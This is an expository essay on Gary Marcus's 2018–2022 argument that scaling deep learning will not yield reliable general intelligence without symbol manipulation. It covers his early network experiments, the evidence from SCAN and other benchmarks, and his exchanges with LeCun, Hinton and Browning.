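# Gary Marcus's case against deep learning scaling, 2018 to 2022

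## Neural networks, symbols and Marcus's early experiments

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University, and one of the best-known critics of deep learning, the technique behind most of the progress in artificial intelligence since 2012. Between 2018 and 2022 he argued that deep learning alone would not produce reliable general intelligence, that larger models would not fix its failures, and that engineers would have to combine it with an older technique, symbol manipulation. Several of the field's founders, above all Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, rejected much of this. His argument predates the deep learning boom and grew out of research on how children learn grammar and experiments from the late 1990s on neural networks small enough that a reader can trace their failures weight by weight.

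### How a network learns and what symbols do

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Some units receive the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Others give the output, with, for example, one unit for each digit from 0 to 9. Hidden units lie in layers between them. Deep learning is machine learning with networks that have many such layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next.

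The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. The network receives an image of a handwritten 2 together with the correct label. An algorithm called back-propagation then works out how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many such corrections, images of a 2 tend to switch on the right output unit, although nobody has written down what a 2 looks like. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) describes what the network has learned as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 had 60 million adjustable parameters and learned from roughly a million labelled pictures.

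Symbol manipulation, by contrast, applies operations to variables. Marcus explains it with school algebra in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. If x = y + 2 and y = 12, one finds x by binding the variable y to the value 12 and applying the operation "add 2", which gives 14. The same steps work for any other number, including one that nobody has tried, because the operation applies to whatever value the variable holds. Ordinary software relies on this, which is why a word processor's copy command works on a document that did not exist when the programmer wrote the command.

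The drawback of symbolic systems is that somebody usually has to write the rules. Marcus concedes that purely symbolic systems can be clunky and have done badly at recognising images and speech, where nobody knows how to state the rules. He uses spell-checking to compare writing rules with learning from data. A programmer can write rules for likely slips, such as swapped letters. A company with enough users can instead learn from logs of their corrections that "teh book" should be "the book". Marcus would combine the two methods, which would make the spell-checker a simple hybrid system.

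### From past tenses to *The Algebraic Mind*

Marcus came to the debate over neural networks and symbols by studying children's grammatical errors. Young children say "goed" and "breaked", which they are very unlikely to have learned from adults. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a neural network that learned English past tenses without any explicit rule, and advocates argued that such networks could also explain the children's errors. Marcus, his doctoral adviser Steven Pinker and several colleagues responded in 1992 with an account that combined a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb with a memory, much like a neural network, that stores irregular forms such as "went". On this view, children say "goed" when they fail to recall "went" and apply the rule instead. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus cites this account as an early hybrid.

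A rule is appealing because it covers verbs nobody has heard before. English speakers can immediately form "outgorbacheved" from the invented verb "outgorbachev". Neural networks of the period were less dependable with unfamiliar verbs. One produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail", an example that Pinker and Alan Prince published in 1988.

In 1999, Marcus and three colleagues published a study that tested for the same ability in seven-month-old infants. The infants listened for two minutes to strings of syllables with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then heard new syllables, some in the old pattern ("wo fe wo") and some in a different one ("wo fe fe"). They looked longer towards the loudspeaker when the pattern changed. Since the infants hadn't heard any of the test syllables before, Marcus concluded that they had learned the pattern itself. Other researchers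 disputed whether the infants needed rules to do this, or only a sensitivity to statistical regularities in the sounds.

Marcus drew this work together in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). Its central claim, as he restated it in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), another Nautilus essay, is that the human mind needs variables, bindings and operations. In the chapter *Relations between Variables*, Marcus argues that some networks carry out operations over variables and others do not, depending on their weights and how they represent their inputs. He rejects both the view that networks are incapable of rules and the view that they always contain hidden ones.

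Deep learning made the front page of the New York Times in November 2012. Marcus responded in The New Yorker on 25 November. He called the technique important, but "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He wrote that it had no obvious way to perform logical inferences and was likely to struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling" or "identical to". He chose "identical to" because he had already tested neural networks on it.

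### The identity experiment

The network had the simple task of returning the number it was given, which is the identity function, f(x) = x. Marcus wrote each number in binary, with one input unit and one output unit per digit, and trained the network only on even numbers, all of which end in 0 in binary. The table shows a four-digit version, which he later used to explain the result.

| Stage | Input | Network's output |
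|---|---|---|
| Training | 0010 (2) | 0010 (2) |
| Training | 0100 (4) | 0100 (4) |
| Training | 1000 (8) | 1000 (8) |
| Training | 1010 (10) | 1010 (10) |
| Test, new even number | 0110 (6) | 0110 (6) |
| Test, new even number | 1110 (14) | 1110 (14) |
| Test, odd number | 0011 (3) | 0010 (2) |
| Test, odd number | 1001 (9) | 1000 (8) |
| Test, odd number | 1111 (15) | 1110 (14) |

The network copies even numbers that were not in its training data, but returns 14 (1110 in binary) when given 15 (1111). When Marcus informally asked people, they consistently answered 1111.

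The cause lies in the arithmetic of back-propagation, which Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, sets out. After each training example, every weight changes by this amount:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activity of the sending unit

The last input unit is 0 in every training example, so the product that determines the change in each of its outgoing weights is also 0. Those weights stay at their random starting values, whatever happens elsewhere in the network.

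Training does change the weights into the last output unit. For a weight that feeds an output unit, the error signal is (target − output) × output × (1 − output). Suppose that early in training the last output is 0.6. Its target is always 0 in training, so the error signal is (0 − 0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4, or −0.144, and the weights from active hidden units go down. This repeats until the last output stays close to 0 whatever the input. The formula also contains no term for the other output units, so learning to copy the first three digits does not teach the network to copy the fourth, even though all the outputs share the same hidden units. When the network is given 1111, the signal from the last input passes through weights that training never changed, to an output that training has pushed close to 0.

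The training space is Marcus's term for the region that the training examples cover. An input lies inside it if each of its digits has a value that the same digit had in at least one training example. In training, each of the first three digits was sometimes 1 but the last never was, so 1110 lies inside the space and 1111 lies outside it. Handling new inputs inside the space is interpolation, and handling inputs outside it is extrapolation. The network in the table interpolates well but does not extrapolate at all.

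The full experiment used strings of ten digits and a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. Marcus varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers and the order of the examples, but the network still got the odd numbers wrong. To give it some experience with the neglected digit, he first trained it to copy all the numbers, odd ones included, and then taught it to reverse the string using even numbers only. It did not extend the reversal to odd numbers, even though the unit for that digit had been switched on during the copying task. The network had to learn each function separately for each digit.

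Marcus got a similar result with words. He trained a simple recurrent network, a type that reads a sentence one word at a time, on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". He then gave it "a blicket is a", where "blicket" is a made-up noun. People tend to complete the sentence with "blicket", but the network sometimes predicted "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes didn't predict any word strongly.

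### How far the result reaches

Marcus acknowledged that the network had made no mathematical error. The training data fit "copy the number", but they fit "copy it if it is even, otherwise subtract one" just as well. The final digit was never 1 in the training examples, and the network continued that pattern. Marcus claimed that people generalise differently. In 1998 this was a claim about psychology, aimed at researchers who wanted to explain the mind through networks without any symbols. Using it against deep learning as engineering also requires assuming that a machine needs this human way of generalising to be reliably intelligent, which is plausible but not tested by the experiment.

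The result also depends on how the network represents numbers. A network with a single input unit that holds the whole number, joined to a single output unit by a weight of 1.0, copies any number. Marcus discusses this kind of network, which can learn to multiply by a constant but can never learn an arbitrary list such as a telephone directory. He regards it as another form of symbol manipulation, with the unit as the variable, its activity as the value, and the connection as the operation.

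Reviewers of the 1998 paper proposed another solution, in which a tiny network that copies one digit slides along the string. Marcus agreed that this would work for every number, but again replied that it amounts to a symbolic program, "repeat for each bit: copy the bit". This is a fair reply to the view that symbols can be dispensed with, which was his target, but it makes his broader position hard to refute. A network's failure counts against networks, while success achieved by treating all digits alike counts for symbols. Marcus did set a condition, that the network should match a reasonable symbolic program in its predictions and intermediate states, but people can still disagree about what is reasonable.

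The reviewers' idea resembles one that deep learning adopted widely. Convolution, which LeCun developed in the late 1980s, applies the same weights at every position in an image, so what a network learns about a circle in the top left corner also holds in the bottom right. In 2018 Marcus granted that convolution solves one class of problems similar to his identity task, those in which an object stays the same when it moves, but he denied that the solution was general. His experiment covers only small networks with a separate weight for every connection and one unit per digit or word. Today's large language models also reuse their weights across positions in a text, and they split rare words into familiar fragments, so inputs untouched by training are far less common. Tests on those models would be needed to show whether they fail in a similar way.

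When Marcus trained the ten-digit network on all 1,024 possible strings, it learned them all. Adding units did not help, and adding more even numbers would not have helped either, but adding odd numbers did. Broad enough training data can thus turn a problem of extrapolation into one of interpolation. This matters for the later dispute over scaling, the practice of improving models with more size, data and computation. The dispute depends largely on whether any amount of data could cover the situations that a general intelligence has to deal with, and Marcus has always thought that it could not.

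### Three texts and three claims

Marcus made his case against deep learning mainly in three places:

- January 2018: *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, a paper that lists ten limits of the deep learning of its day.
- 2019: *Rebooting AI*, a book with the computer scientist Ernest Davis.
- March 2022: *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the Nautilus essay, which takes on scaling directly.

The 2018 paper appeared two years before OpenAI researchers published their scaling laws for language models. It mostly concerns networks that learn to classify from labelled examples, so part of it has dated. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning correctly observed in Noema in 2022 that systems such as GPT-3 need no hand-labelled data, which made Marcus's complaint about labels moot. But his objection about generalisation did not depend on labels. In 2018 he had also considered learning without them,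 including LeCun's own proposal to train networks to predict the next frame of a video, and he expected the resulting systems to still need large amounts of data and lack explicit variables.

Marcus makes three separate claims in these texts: that deep learning is not enough for general intelligence, that scaling will not fix its failures, and that the remedy must include symbol manipulation. He often argues for them together, but evidence against one does not always refute the others. If scaling stalled but a new network design succeeded, deep learning would have been enough after all. Deep learning might instead need to be combined with a method that does not involve symbols. Or a network might learn to manipulate symbols through training alone, in which case Marcus would be right that symbols matter, even though no engineer had built them in.

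## Marcus's case on generalisation, reasoning and reliability

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus argued that deep learning is a statistical technique that works well when data are plentiful and new cases closely resemble old ones, and that people expected too much of it when these conditions do not hold. He found no fault with the mathematics behind it. The paper lists ten limits, which concern how networks learn, how they reason and how reliable they are.

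### Ten limits

One limit is that deep learning needs a great deal of data, whereas a person can learn a new concept from one sentence. Marcus invents the word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, and readers know at once whether they have one. Another limit is that what networks learn transfers poorly to new situations. DeepMind's Atari-playing system learned to dig a tunnel through the bricks in Breakout, and a popular video credited it with realising that this was the best technique. Marcus thought it had only learned which moves worked in particular situations, and had no concept of a wall or a tunnel.

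Four more limits are about reasoning:

- **Hierarchy.** Most language models of the time treated a sentence as a string of words. In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", the words "the Atlantic set a record" stand side by side, but it was the teenager who set it.
- **Open-ended inference.** Systems could find an answer that a passage stated outright. They did much worse when they had to combine sentences or add background knowledge.
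- **Prior knowledge.** Researchers seldom built in what people already knew. One network learned about falling towers from pixels, without Newton's laws.
- **Causation.** Networks learn correlations. Children's height and vocabulary increase together, but growing taller doesn't teach a child words.

The last four concern reliability. A network's millions of parameters have no labels a programmer could read, so its answers are hard to explain. Deep learning also depends on a stable world. Marcus expected it to fail in changeable fields such as finance, much as Google Flu Trends had when it tracked flu through web searches and missed the peak of the 2013 season. Networks are easy to fool: one mistook a parking sign covered in stickers for a refrigerator, and another mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Finally, networks are hard to engineer with, because nobody can guarantee how a trained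 component will behave in new conditions, whereas aircraft designers can guarantee this for their parts.

Some of Marcus's examples have dated, and a chatbot can now give sensible answers about "schmister" once someone defines the word. But his explanation does not depend on the examples. He traced many of the limits to weak extrapolation, the failure he had found in his identity experiment, and named four: the need for data, poor transfer, weak open-ended inference and the ease of fooling networks. If a network can handle only cases that lie among its training examples, those examples have to cover every case it will be given, which takes a lot of data. A slightly altered game or an input designed to fool the network may fall outside them, and many of the countless things that a text can imply will too.

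The other limits fit this account less well. A network could generalise perfectly and still be opaque, and Marcus accepted that opacity might not matter if systems were robust enough.

### Three experiments from 2017

Marcus used other researchers' recent work to show that the old problem persisted in modern networks. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested 16 published systems that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by adding one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. A system that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added that a quarterback of that name had worn number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The systems' mean score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%.

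For this test the researchers used whichever of up to five added sentences hurt each system most. With a single random sentence the systems averaged about 47%, while people's scores fell only from 93% to 89%, so the gap remains large on the fairer comparison. Jia and Liang also retrained one system on paragraphs with distractors, and its score on the original test rose from 35% to 70%. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the false answers, it scored 39%, hardly better than without the retraining. The system seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence. This supports Marcus's view that extra data can correct a specific failure without removing the underlying weakness. However, the weakness was not unique to deep learning, since one of the 16 systems was a simple statistical baseline rather than a neural network, and it also lost more than half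 its score.

The second experiment used the video game Breakout. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the startup Vicarious tested A3C, a DeepMind method that learns by trial and error from the game score. They trained it on the standard game and then changed the layout. With the paddle a few pixels higher, A3C averaged 0.6 points, or 11.1 if the researchers also gave it information about the objects on the screen. Vicarious's own system, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and uses them to plan, averaged 41.4. With a wall in the middle of the screen, A3C scored 9.6 without the object information and 8.0 with it, while Vicarious's system scored 35.2.

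These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so readers can't tell how well it had learned the game or how far its score fell. They were also promoting a rival product, and Marcus noted that it apparently lacked the DeepMind system's ability to learn many different games.

The third experiment is the closest to Marcus's own. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built a miniature language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. A network has to translate each command into actions; for example, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of the recurrent networks then common in machine translation, and held back different commands from training in each test.

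| Test | What the network had to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Carry out a random fifth of the commands after training on the rest | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" | Use "turn left" in longer commands after meeting it only alone | 90.3% |
| Longer sequences | Produce 24 to 48 actions after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| "Jump" | Use "jump" in longer commands after meeting it only alone | 1.2% |

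The difference between the "turn left" and "jump" results reflects what was in the training data. Commands such as "walk left" also produce a left turn, so that action appeared in many contexts. The jumping action appeared only with the word "jump" on its own. The networks could carry out "run twice" and "jump", but almost never "jump twice". When Lake and Baroni added 8 longer commands with "jump" to the training data, the score on the remaining ones rose to 38%, and with 32 it reached 88%. The networks learned gradually from examples, whereas a person would apply a rule at once.

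A small translation test gave the same result. A network whose training included a thousand repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French equivalent correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy". The test with longer sequences is harder to interpret because length was not the only thing that had changed. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) reports that about 80% of the test commands contain a pattern, such as "walk around left thrice", that never occurs in training.

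### The replies of January 2018

Marcus posted his paper on 2 January 2018, and the first prominent objections came within days. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich called it disappointing and replied that "DL learns representations as well as mappings". A translation network, for instance, builds an internal representation of the source sentence before it writes the translation, and Dietterich said this worked better than anything symbolic AI had produced. He also described deep learning as a new style of programming whose reusable building blocks researchers were still working out. LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, agreed with Dietterich and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which depends on labelled examples. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reported that LeCun also said Marcus had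 made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

Marcus had already answered both objections in the paper. He granted that networks form their own intermediate representations, such as units that respond to horizontal lines, but argued that these are too superficial to carry over to new cases. The SCAN experiment supports this. Lake and Baroni measured how similar the network's internal representations of different commands were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. "Run" was close to "look", at 0.73, but the command most similar to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network's representation of "jump" therefore did not mark it as the same kind of word as "run".

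On LeCun's point, Marcus had considered learning without labels and expected it to do little better, though most of his evidence did come from supervised systems. The Breakout study is an exception, since A3C learned from the game score.

Dietterich's remark about programming was the broader objection. If researchers were still discovering how to build and train networks, failures from 2017 could not show what deep learning would never do.

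### Networks that learned to recombine

Lake and Baroni later supplied some of the best evidence for that objection. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), published in Nature, they used a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and changed its training rather than adding symbolic machinery. The network trained on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own invented grammar. In each episode, it received a few example commands with their outputs and had to produce the outputs for new commands. Because word meanings changed between episodes, memorising them didn't help, and the network had to learn to infer meanings and combine them.

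On a new grammar of this kind, 25 people gave the correct output 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, because the researchers had included such mistakes in its training. A variant of the method cut the same transformer's error rate on the "jump" test in SCAN from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22%. So the failure of 2017 came from how researchers had trained the networks rather than from a limit of neural networks as such.

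But the method still had a 100% error rate on SCAN's longer sequences. Lake and Baroni concluded that the network succeeds when a new task resembles the tasks it was trained on, even if the commands are new. Marcus's distinction between interpolation and extrapolation therefore applies here to tasks instead of examples.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation, ignoring which word stood for which colour or operation. In 179 of them, the combination of operations had already occurred in training. In the three worst episodes, the network got 41%, 52% and 54% of the answers right, and in one it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". How much this matters depends on one's view of human compositionality. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) suggests that it may reach beyond all previous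 experience, in which case the network falls short, or that people too may have acquired the skill through long practice on similar tasks.

Large language models offer another way to address the problem. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 a few worked examples of how to split a long SCAN command into shorter ones and translate them step by step. Without further training, the model got 99.7% of the longer sequences right, compared with about 16% with other prompts. But the researchers had chosen the examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, so the model was carrying out a method they had supplied.

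By 2025, many systems had near-perfect scores on tests like SCAN. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that these systems need either extra training data or drastic design changes that nobody has shown to work at scale beyond these tests. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) that, for vision, the variety of combinations in the training data matters more than the amount of data. The well-known image models they tested did better than chance on new combinations, but far from perfectly. Marcus was therefore right that ordinary training does not guarantee systematic generalisation, but wrong if he meant that networks could not acquire it.

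### *Rebooting AI* and the argument about trust

In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Ernest Davis turned this technical argument into one about trust. They told InfoQ that they wanted to separate real accomplishments from "showy but superficial stunts" and to argue that learning from large data sets is inherently limited. Marcus had argued in a November 2017 talk, reported in MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017), that 80% accuracy may be enough for advertising or recommendations, but not for medical diagnosis or driverless cars.

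The book describes three gaps between impressive demonstrations and reliable systems. The gullibility gap is people's tendency to credit machines with human understanding on little evidence. The illusory progress gap is the habit of mistaking success on an easy problem for success on a hard one. Newspapers did this when they reported that computers could read better than people, based on results from tests like the one Jia and Liang attacked. The robustness gap is the assumption that a system that works most of the time needs only a little more effort to work all of the time. Marcus and Davis thought this final step could be the hardest, and their main example was driverless cars.

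*How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (Marcus and Davis, 2019), a New York Times essay that accompanied the book, gave examples of systems that had not earned people's confidence. In one test, Amazon's software compared the faces of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and reported 28 matches, all false. That is one error in nearly half a million comparisons, yet the software linked one member in 19 to a stranger's arrest. Even a low error rate can be unacceptable, depending on the use.

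Not all of their examples are failures of extrapolation, however. An Amazon program for vetting job applicants discriminated against women because it had learned from past applications, most of them from men, and accurately reproduced their pattern. Better generalisation alone would not have fixed the bias.

Marcus and Davis's remedy was what they called deep understanding, in which a system has an internal model of who did what, when, where and why, and uses it to reason about what is left unstated. The book illustrates this with a children's story in which a boy finds a wallet and asks a man whether he has lost one. The man slaps his pocket. Any reader knows that he is checking for his wallet and that until then he had thought it was there, although neither is stated. Marcus and Davis believed that a system needs concepts of time, space and causality to draw such conclusions, and that larger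 collections of text would not provide them.

### Driving

In 2018 Marcus warned that the field might suffer a sharp downturn if driverless cars proved unsafe at scale or never achieved full autonomy. Where Waymo operates, neither has happened. Its cars give more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel, Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A system that relies heavily on neural networks can therefore drive more safely than people.

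The failures that remain look much like those Marcus predicted. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The cars had mastered ordinary traffic better than most people, but they had not learned to deal with a police car blocking the road, which people find easy to understand even if they have never seen it happen.

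Waymo's success is also weaker evidence for deep learning alone than the safety figures suggest. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which trained networks interpret the sensor data, predict what other road users will do and propose a path. The system also keeps explicit representations of objects and road layout, and a separate onboard layer checks the proposed path. The cars use lidar and detailed maps, and drive only in areas that Waymo has prepared, so they avoid many unfamiliar situations. Trained networks therefore handle most of the driving task, but within a structure that engineers designed. This is evidence against the general claim that networks are too unreliable for such tasks, but hardly against the claim that deep learning needs other components to support it.

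### Radiology

In 2016, Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would clearly do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Marcus opened his 2022 Nautilus essay with this remark and observed that no radiologist had lost a job to a machine.

The forecast looked no better in 2025. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. The clinic also used more than 250 AI models in radiology to sharpen images, take measurements and flag possible problems. Hinton told the newspaper that his 2016 remark had been too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not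 the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together.

Employment is a poor test of Marcus's argument, though, because hospitals might go on hiring radiologists even if software read every image perfectly. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, the law generally requires a physician to sign the report, and demand for scans keeps growing. A study by John Zech and colleagues in PLOS Medicine (2018) offers more direct evidence. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, it scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same hospitals but 0.82 on those from a third. Networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital system almost without error. Since pneumonia was far more common in X-rays from one system, a network could improve its score by recognising the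 hospital instead of the disease.

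## Whether symbols must be built in: Marcus, LeCun and Hinton

A network can predict pneumonia by recognising the hospital instead of the disease, a useful correlation that requires no knowledge of pneumonia. In *The Next Decade in AI* (February 2020), Marcus argued that larger data sets would not supply such knowledge, and that engineers should build systems that represent it explicitly and reason with it. LeCun and Hinton agreed that the networks of the time reasoned poorly, but they expected better networks to learn to reason without a separate symbolic component.

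### The four-part proposal

Marcus's goal was what he called robust AI, a system that applies what it knows across a wide range of problems as dependably as an ordinary adult. He named four requirements and suggested that researchers tackle them roughly in this order:

1. A hybrid architecture, in which networks learn from data and symbolic operations handle abstractions.
2. A large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, such as the fact that liquid usually escapes from a broken bottle. The system would learn most of this, but would start with frameworks for time, space and causality.
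3. Reasoning that draws conclusions from this knowledge, even when information is incomplete.
4. Cognitive models, which are running records of a particular situation: who and what is in it, what properties they have, and how these change.

To show what was missing, Marcus gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, a text in which someone leaves clothes at the dry cleaners, has not yet collected them and asks where they are. GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house", which is a place, as the question required, but not where the clothes were.

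Marcus used this example to argue for cognitive models, but answering the question would require all four parts of the system. A trained network would turn the sentences into symbolic statements. The cognitive model would list the clothes as an object and bind their location to the cleaners. The knowledge store would supply the rule that things stay where somebody leaves them until somebody moves them. The reasoning component would then check for a later event that moved the clothes, find none, and answer "at the dry cleaners". If the next sentence mentioned that a friend had picked them up, the system would change one entry in the model without changing the rule. Marcus wanted symbols because the same rule would work just as well for a car at a garage or an object with an invented name.

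No system could do all of this in 2020. Marcus's best example of the reasoning part was CYC, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat launched in 1984. People working on the project put thousands of person-years into writing common-sense facts in formal logic. CYC could draw subtle conclusions about what the characters in Romeo and Juliet know and intend, but only after engineers had translated the plot into logic by hand. GPT-2 could take in ordinary text but kept no record of the situation the text described. Marcus hoped that hybrids would be able to both take in text and reason about it, though he admitted that nobody had automated the step from text to a rich cognitive model, and he called hybrids necessary but not sufficient. His proposal is a research programme rather than a design, so no single system is likely to prove or refute it.

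In his 2022 Nautilus essay, Marcus gave four reasons for preferring hybrids. First, much of the world's knowledge, from recipes to history, exists mainly in symbolic form, and relearning it all from scratch would be foolish. Second, deep learning struggled even with arithmetic. Third, symbols were better for arithmetic, for representing how parts make up wholes and for querying databases, and engineers can formally verify symbolic programs, as they do with microprocessor designs. Fourth, networks are black boxes, and linking them to explicit symbols might make them easier to understand.

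The first reason was already weak in 2022, because language models learn recipes and history from ordinary text. The second and third are good reasons to give an AI system symbolic tools, but they don't show that the system's own reasoning has to be symbolic, which is the claim Hinton denied.

### Hinton's case for vectors

According to Marcus, who attended a 2015 talk by Hinton at Stanford called "Aetherial Symbols" and wrote about it in Nautilus in 2018, Hinton described the idea of reasoning with formal symbols as being as mistaken as the luminiferous aether, the medium physicists once believed light needed to travel through. Also in 2015, Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the third of deep learning's best-known pioneers, ended a review in Nature with a call for new paradigms to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". A vector here is a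 list of numbers, such as the activity levels of a group of units. The three still wanted AI to reason, but by a different mechanism. Just before that call, they predicted that progress would come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning. Marcus's 2018 essay leaves out the words "by operations" when quoting the review, but he quoted it correctly in 2022.

In their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) explain that vectors are attractive because they can resemble one another, whereas a symbol has no internal structure. If a network represents Tuesday and Thursday by similar vectors, much of what it learns about one day automatically applies to the other. The three researchers endorse the aims of symbolic AI, including the ability to manipulate "abstract variables, types, and instances", but want networks to achieve them with vectors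 so that the networks can still learn gradually from data.

Hinton had worked on this himself. In *Using matrices to model symbolic relationship* (2008), Sutskever and Hinton trained a system to represent both objects and relations as matrices (grids of numbers). Multiplying the matrices captured facts such as "2 plus 3 is 5" and "Christopher's wife is Penelope". The system generalised very well, though only in two small domains, modular arithmetic and family trees.

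Hinton's fullest statement of his view from these years is a 2020 interview in MIT Technology Review, *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton*. He recalled an old dispute over whether people think in pictures or in symbolic descriptions, and said both sides had wrongly assumed that the mind's contents must resemble things people use outside it, such as images or sentences. He guessed that symbols "just exist out there in the external world", while the brain operates on large vectors.

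Marcus twice quoted Hinton's prediction from this interview that deep learning would "be able to do everything", but left out what followed. Hinton immediately added that this would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs", particularly in getting vectors to implement reasoning, as well as a massive increase in scale. He also called the symbolic approach "a perfectly reasonable thing to try". According to Nautilus, he had earlier been harsher, telling European leaders that further investment in symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake".

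Marcus's main objection was the one he had given his early reviewers, that such a network might simply be implementing symbols. He proposed to settle this by examining the parts of a successful network. If they matched the parts of a symbolic system, both approaches would have succeeded, and if none did, it would be "a defeat for symbol-manipulation". The test is fair in principle, and it makes his position more definite than it had been in 1998. But it is hard to carry out on a network with billions of weights, and both sides could claim success if only some parts matched.

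### The exchange in Noema

Browning and LeCun answered Marcus's Nautilus essay a few months after it appeared, in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (Noema, 2022). They wrote that everyone in deep learning agreed that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. The field disagreed about whether engineers had to build this ability in or networks could learn it.

Browning and LeCun thought that networks were already learning to manipulate symbols, and that the skill comes in degrees. Models such as GPT-3 showed some common sense, logic and ability to combine words in new ways, though not reliably. The image generator DALL-E could draw a Roman sculpture of a bearded philosopher in a tropical shirt, but when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes made the beagle pink or put the harness on the squirrel. Browning and LeCun thought better training might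 fix such errors, but they took Marcus to see them as proof that DALL-E was not reasoning with symbols at all.

Browning and LeCun objected to a built-in symbolic module partly on technical grounds. Back-propagation relies on small adjustments to the weights, so every step between the weights and the answer has to respond smoothly to them. Training cannot send corrections back through a rule that either applies or does not. Browning and LeCun also feared that such a module would become a bottleneck for all reasoning and would prevent networks from finding solutions that no programmer had thought of. They added that researchers had worked on hybrids since the 1980s, often with much worse results than plain neural networks. Still, they did not want that research to stop, and they rejected the idea that anyone could reach human-like intelligence "just by scaling up".

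Marcus replied in the same magazine with *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, arguing that how a system acquires an ability is a separate question from how it works afterwards. In his view, a system that learns to manipulate symbols and then does so alongside a neural network is a hybrid, even if nobody programmed the symbols. He also denied that symbols rule out gradual training, since researchers were trying many ways to combine the two, including translating rules into networks and extracting rules from them.

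Marcus accepted that symbol manipulation could be learned ("of course it could"), but he thought it more likely that some of it was innate. One piece of evidence was his 1999 experiment with seven-month-old infants and syllable patterns. The result is a problem for Browning and LeCun, who described symbols mainly as a cultural invention for coordinating with other people and did not discuss infants. But it does not show that the ability is innate, because a seven-month-old has already heard a great deal of speech. Later work suggests that even newborns can extend such patterns, which would be stronger evidence.

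Marcus's other evidence was convolution, LeCun's own invention. Networks with this built-in structure learned to recognise digits more accurately than simpler networks without it. Marcus asked why LeCun accepted convolution, and six built-in modules in his newer design, but objected to symbols. The digit results show that the right built-in structure can help a network learn, but they don't show whether symbol manipulation is the right structure.

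Each side also misdescribed the other. Browning and LeCun wrote that Marcus thought a system without symbol manipulation at the start would never have it. But in *The Algebraic Mind* he had left open whether such a system could acquire it, and in 2020 he had called it conceivable that deep learning would provide a real alternative to symbols. He also had not said that deep learning could make no further progress.

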